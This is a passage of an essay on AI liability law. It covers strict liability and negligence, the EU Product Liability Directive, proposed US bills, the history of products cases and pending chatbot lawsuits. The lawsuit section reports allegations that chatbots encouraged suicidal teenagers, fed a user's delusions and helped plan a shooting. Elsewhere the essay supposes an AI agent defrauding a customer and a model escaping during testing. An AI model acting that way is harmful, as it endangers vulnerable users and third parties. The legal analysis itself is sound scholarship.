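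The example also shows how the prospect of a legal rule can discourage harm before the rule exists. A new statute usually applies only to conduct after it takes effect. Judge-made rules usually apply to past conduct as well, including the conduct that led to the lawsuit, although courts sometimes limit a new rule to future cases. A developer choosing its precautions in 2026 therefore has to consider what a court might decide in 2030, so the 20 percent in the example is partly a forecast of future law.

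This weakens the claim that developers face no legal pressure until courts settle the rules. Weil largely accepts this, writing that companies' decisions are shaped by "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards". But he objects that courts cannot credibly announce their policies in advance, and that if AI advances very quickly, early cases may not come in time to create the expectation. A statute would then help by raising the developer's estimate from 20 percent to above 40. It could equally lower the estimate, as Section 230 did for websites.

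### Which rule to write

Supporters of early legislation disagree about what the rule should be. Weil wants strict liability, partly because a victim suing for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and current law does not count leaving the system unbuilt as one. He also argues that negligence encourages companies to adopt established safety practices but gives them little reason to invent new ones.

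Rachum-Twaig (2020), in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, thinks strict liability could be too heavy a burden because manufacturers cannot necessarily foresee what a learning machine will do. He proposes that the law set some precautions in advance, such as monitoring the robot, building in an emergency brake, and providing ongoing support and patches. A company would be presumed negligent if it did not take them. If it did, it would be immune from some claims, including products liability, and a victim would have to prove negligence. He bases this proposal on the unpredictability of robots and the difficulty of treating them as legal agents. He does not rely on Ogburn or the internet study when he sets out the problem.

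His rule would tell developers more clearly what to do, but new technology could more easily make it obsolete. The difficulty Bennett Moses describes in drafting a law about car brakes also applies to an emergency brake for software, especially if a future system can work around the brake. Strict liability names no particular device, so it should stay relevant for longer, but it leaves developers to work out which precautions are worth taking.

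### The main rules in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is the most important rule already enacted. The EU adopted it in 2024 to replace a 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so someone injured in 2027 by a product sold in 2025 will generally have to rely on the old rules.

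The Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. They also remain responsible for defects in their own later updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

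Two provisions help claimants who cannot tell how a complicated system works. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

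The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally, so a business that lost money in something like the CrowdStrike failure would have no claim under it. Some countries also keep a defence that lets a company escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect. This defence could matter a good deal for unpredictable AI.

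This rule is hardly proactive for ordinary software, because lawyers had argued for decades about whether the 1985 directive covered software. It comes much earlier in the life of the newest AI systems, and it extends a familiar form of liability to them.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats the two directives as part of an emerging consensus that conventional liability does not suit AI, but the withdrawal suggests that any such consensus does not extend to how the law should change.

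US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights, which is close to what Rustad and Koenig had asked for. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

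States have been considering their own rules. One Rhode Island proposal would presume that an AI system had the state of mind a tort requires. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) objects that state legislators and judges lack the tools to make AI liability consistent, enforceable and fair.

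## Can courts adapt tort law to AI without new statutes?

Some legal scholars think judges can already handle AI cases under existing tort law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that fraud and carelessness stay much the same whatever machine is involved, so general rules still work when the technology changes. Lawmakers who write a special rule early have to guess how the technology will develop, and a wrong guess may stay in the statute. Large companies also have the most influence over the drafting and can best afford to comply.

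Dickinson gives the elevator as one example. Judges handled elevator accidents mostly under the ordinary duty of care, while legislatures passed some odd statutes. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, or just over two miles per hour. In 1901 Minnesota required elevator operators to have licences, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson also cites a recent law that favours incumbents, Mississippi's age-check requirement for social media, which led the small network Bluesky to leave the state.

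These are mostly rules about how to build or run something. A proactive liability rule can be much more general, as when the EU decided that software counts as a product. But old general rules can also fail plaintiffs, as one of Dickinson's own footnotes shows. In 1895 a Wisconsin court applied a general common-law rule to reject a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it.

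Dickinson is more convincing on defamation. In 1983 a Georgia court allowed a libel claim over a phone book that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The shop did not have to show that anyone intended the insult. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be liable if a defective design makes its chatbot defame someone, or if the company learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it.

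Physical injuries are harder to handle, for example if a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and no engineer can find the error. Dickinson describes several options. A court could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance, or impose strict liability. It could compare the car's safety record with those of human drivers and other automated cars. Or it could apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident. In 2013 a federal court let a claim over a Toyota's sudden acceleration go ahead even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug.

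Anat Lior, in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), also argues that existing tort doctrines can cover harms from AI. But when several doctrines could apply, developers still don't know which one a court will use. Dickinson deliberately avoids choosing one, and his options range from no liability to strict liability.

### Two changes to negligence

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main form of liability for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Products liability would not cover some harms because nobody sold anything, for example when a model escapes during internal testing or is stolen. Negligence also lets a court consider benefits that the developer isn't paid for. A model that finds security flaws may protect millions of strangers, and a developer that had to pay for every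 misuse might not release it.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. The first concerns the duty of care. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to keep her online business profitable, and the agent, which its developer never tested properly, defrauds a customer. The customer has lost only money, so under the economic loss rule the developer owed him no duty. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. The customer could then sue, though he would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

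He keeps the duty narrow on purpose. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, for instance, could expose a company to lawsuits when it retires a chatbot that users have grown attached to.

The second change would make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to kill himself. His parents would normally need evidence of what the developer did wrong, and they may struggle to find an independent expert because many specialists used to work for AI companies or rely on them for access to models. Under the "malfunction doctrine" that Ramakrishnan borrows from products liability, the chatbot's behaviour would be enough to let a jury decide whether the developer was careless. The jury could still decide for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

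Judges could plausibly make both changes. In 2023 New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial. But the court stressed that the bank knew or should have known about the employee's past behaviour, and a dissenting judge would have applied the usual rule. Another court could easily refuse to extend the decision to software.

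In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article entitled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He no longer thinks tort law is enough and calls for regulation in advance, partly because dangerous capabilities are emerging and partly because the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for evidence of harm.

*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), by the law professor Catherine Sharkey, treats product lawsuits as a source of information for later regulation, as they have been for medical products. Discovery can force a company to hand over test results that regulators have never seen. But it can't produce results of tests that the company chose not to run, and a settlement may keep existing results private. The prospect of having to disclose results could also discourage developers from running more tests.

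### From MacPherson to strict liability

The best historical evidence that courts can adapt tort law case by case comes from defective products. Under a rule usually traced to *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an 1842 English case, an injured person generally could not sue a manufacturer without a contract with it. This requirement, called "privity", defeated the elevator claim in 1895. Courts made exceptions for especially dangerous goods, as New York's highest court did for mislabelled poison in 1852.

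In 1910 Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel broke and the car collapsed. He had bought it from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick could be liable for failing to inspect the wheel. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a carelessly made car is dangerous, and that Buick knew people other than the dealer would drive it. The old rule would have limited Buick's duty to the dealer, the person least likely to use the car.

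Other courts followed at different speeds. A federal appeals court had rejected a similar claim against Cadillac in 1915 but reversed itself in the same case in 1919. Massachusetts kept the privity rule until 1946.

*MacPherson* still required proof of carelessness, and courts took decades more to drop that requirement:

- **1944:** In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court upheld her award using *res ipsa loquitur*. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that manufacturers should be strictly liable, partly because an injured person cannot know what went wrong in the factory.
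- **1960:** In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, the steering of a new Plymouth failed. New Jersey's highest court let the injured driver recover without proving negligence and refused to enforce a disclaimer in the sales contract.
- **1963:** In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a power tool, Traynor's view became the law of California.
- **1965:** The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a similar rule in its summary of tort law. Most states adopted some version of it.

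In these cases, judges adapted tort law without a general products liability statute, and Congress did not provide for national car safety standards until 1966. But the changes came slowly: *MacPherson* was decided 74 years after *Winterbottom*, and Traynor waited 19 years for his court to agree with him. In the meantime, a driver hurt by a defective wheel had a worse claim in Massachusetts than in New York because the two states' laws differed. Change also depended on plaintiffs pursuing their cases, and if Buick had settled with MacPherson, New York would have had to wait for another plaintiff.

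The privity rule is the better example of legal lag, because it made less sense once manufacturers sold mainly through dealers. This is Bennett Moses's problem of a rule that outlives its justification. The move to strict liability is a less clear example, since judges also had to change their minds about whether a careful manufacturer should pay. Dickinson points out that courts have since moved back towards negligence for defective designs and inadequate warnings, which is hard to explain if strict liability was an overdue adjustment.

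### The chatbot lawsuits

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October. In May 2025 a federal trial judge let most of her claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product for the claims about its design features. The judge was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

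In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no appeals court would review the ruling. Other judges can cite it but do not have to follow it, and state courts have the final word on their own tort law. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has yet clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

*Raine v. OpenAI* could produce such a ruling. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued on 26 August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*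 (2025). The company also describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", which could take it outside products liability.

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) then grouped the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI for joint handling, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order barred further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over, which postponed the stage at which Garcia had won her ruling. But grouping could eventually produce a stronger precedent, because a single appellate district will review the coordinated cases.

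Two other suits blame ChatGPT for feeding the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in *Lyons v. OpenAI*.

| Case | Harm | Suit filed | First reported ruling | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025: most claims proceed; app is a product for design claims | Settlement agreed January 2026 |
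| *Raine v. OpenAI* | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026: grouped with other cases | Pending |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026: grouped with other cases | Pending |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026: may run alongside the state case | Pending |
| Florida State University shooting | April 2025 | By May 2026 | None reported | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |

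Only the *Garcia* ruling addressed whether the AI system was a product. The judge in *Lyons* decided only that the state case might not resolve everything, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. In the Florida State University case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI responds that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A decision on that argument would matter beyond products liability, because every negligence claim requires a duty.

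In the first four cases, the plaintiffs sued between four and eight months after the deaths, and the first reported ruling came within another seven months. Courts can move faster in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

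A final judgment takes much longer. *Huang v. Tesla* concerned a driver who died in 2018 when his car, running on Autopilot, steered into a highway barrier. Tesla settled with his family in 2024, just before trial. In another Autopilot case, a jury ordered Tesla in August 2025 to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash. That wait was roughly as long as MacPherson's, even though the Tesla cases did not require anyone to decide whether a car is a product.

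The chatbot cases show that judges will hear claims about a new kind of machine without a new statute, and fairly quickly. Like Rustad and Koenig's database, they can't show how many injured people never sue. They also mostly involve deaths, which tort law takes most seriously, and chat logs give the families unusually good evidence. None of the five involves an AI agent that only causes financial harm, such as losing someone's savings. Some suits over other harms are under way, including a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Elon Musk's Grok. A federal judge has refused to pause or transfer it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that decision is little indication of who will win.

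State governments have also started to sue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Rustad excluded such public enforcement from his count of internet cases, and a count of private AI lawsuits would exclude it too. These suits give Dickinson some support, since an old prohibition on deceiving customers needs little adjustment to cover a chatbot, but they may not compensate the people who were hurt.

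### Statutes that leave work for the courts

A legislature can settle one disputed question and leave the rest to judges. In 2025, California passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove the other parts of their claims. A second California law that year lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Both passed within two years of Setzer's death and before the *Garcia* settlement, so the legislature moved faster than the appeals courts.

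Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would also work as a statute. The legislature would say that a serious malfunction allows a jury to infer carelessness, and courts would decide what counts as one. Developers and victims would know the basic rule without waiting for a suitable case, and the drafters would not have to predict how future models will fail. The EU's presumptions about defective products work similarly.

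He also suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer harms someone and fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. This would at least weaken the incentive not to look for incidents. He also proposes penalising a developer after a catastrophe if it left out a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the disaster. The standard would rise as the industry improved, without any new legislation. But there are only a handful of leading developers, and they could protect themselves by all leaving out the same expensive precaution.

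Under common law, courts can find a company negligent even if it followed industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lacked working radios and missed storm warnings, Judge Learned Hand refused to treat custom as the measure of reasonable care, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A statute could therefore penalise companies that fall behind their competitors, and courts could still find that the whole industry had been careless.

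The American Law Institute may help connect case law and legislation. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by law professor Mark Geistfeld. The project will produce "Principles", which recommend rules to courts and legislatures but bind neither. When the Institute published its strict liability rule in 1965, it could draw on *Henningsen*, *Greenman* and half a century of cases after *MacPherson*. It has very few chatbot cases to draw on, so it will have to propose rules before most courts have considered the problem. A legislature could enact a proposed rule at any time, but a judge would have to wait for a suitable case.
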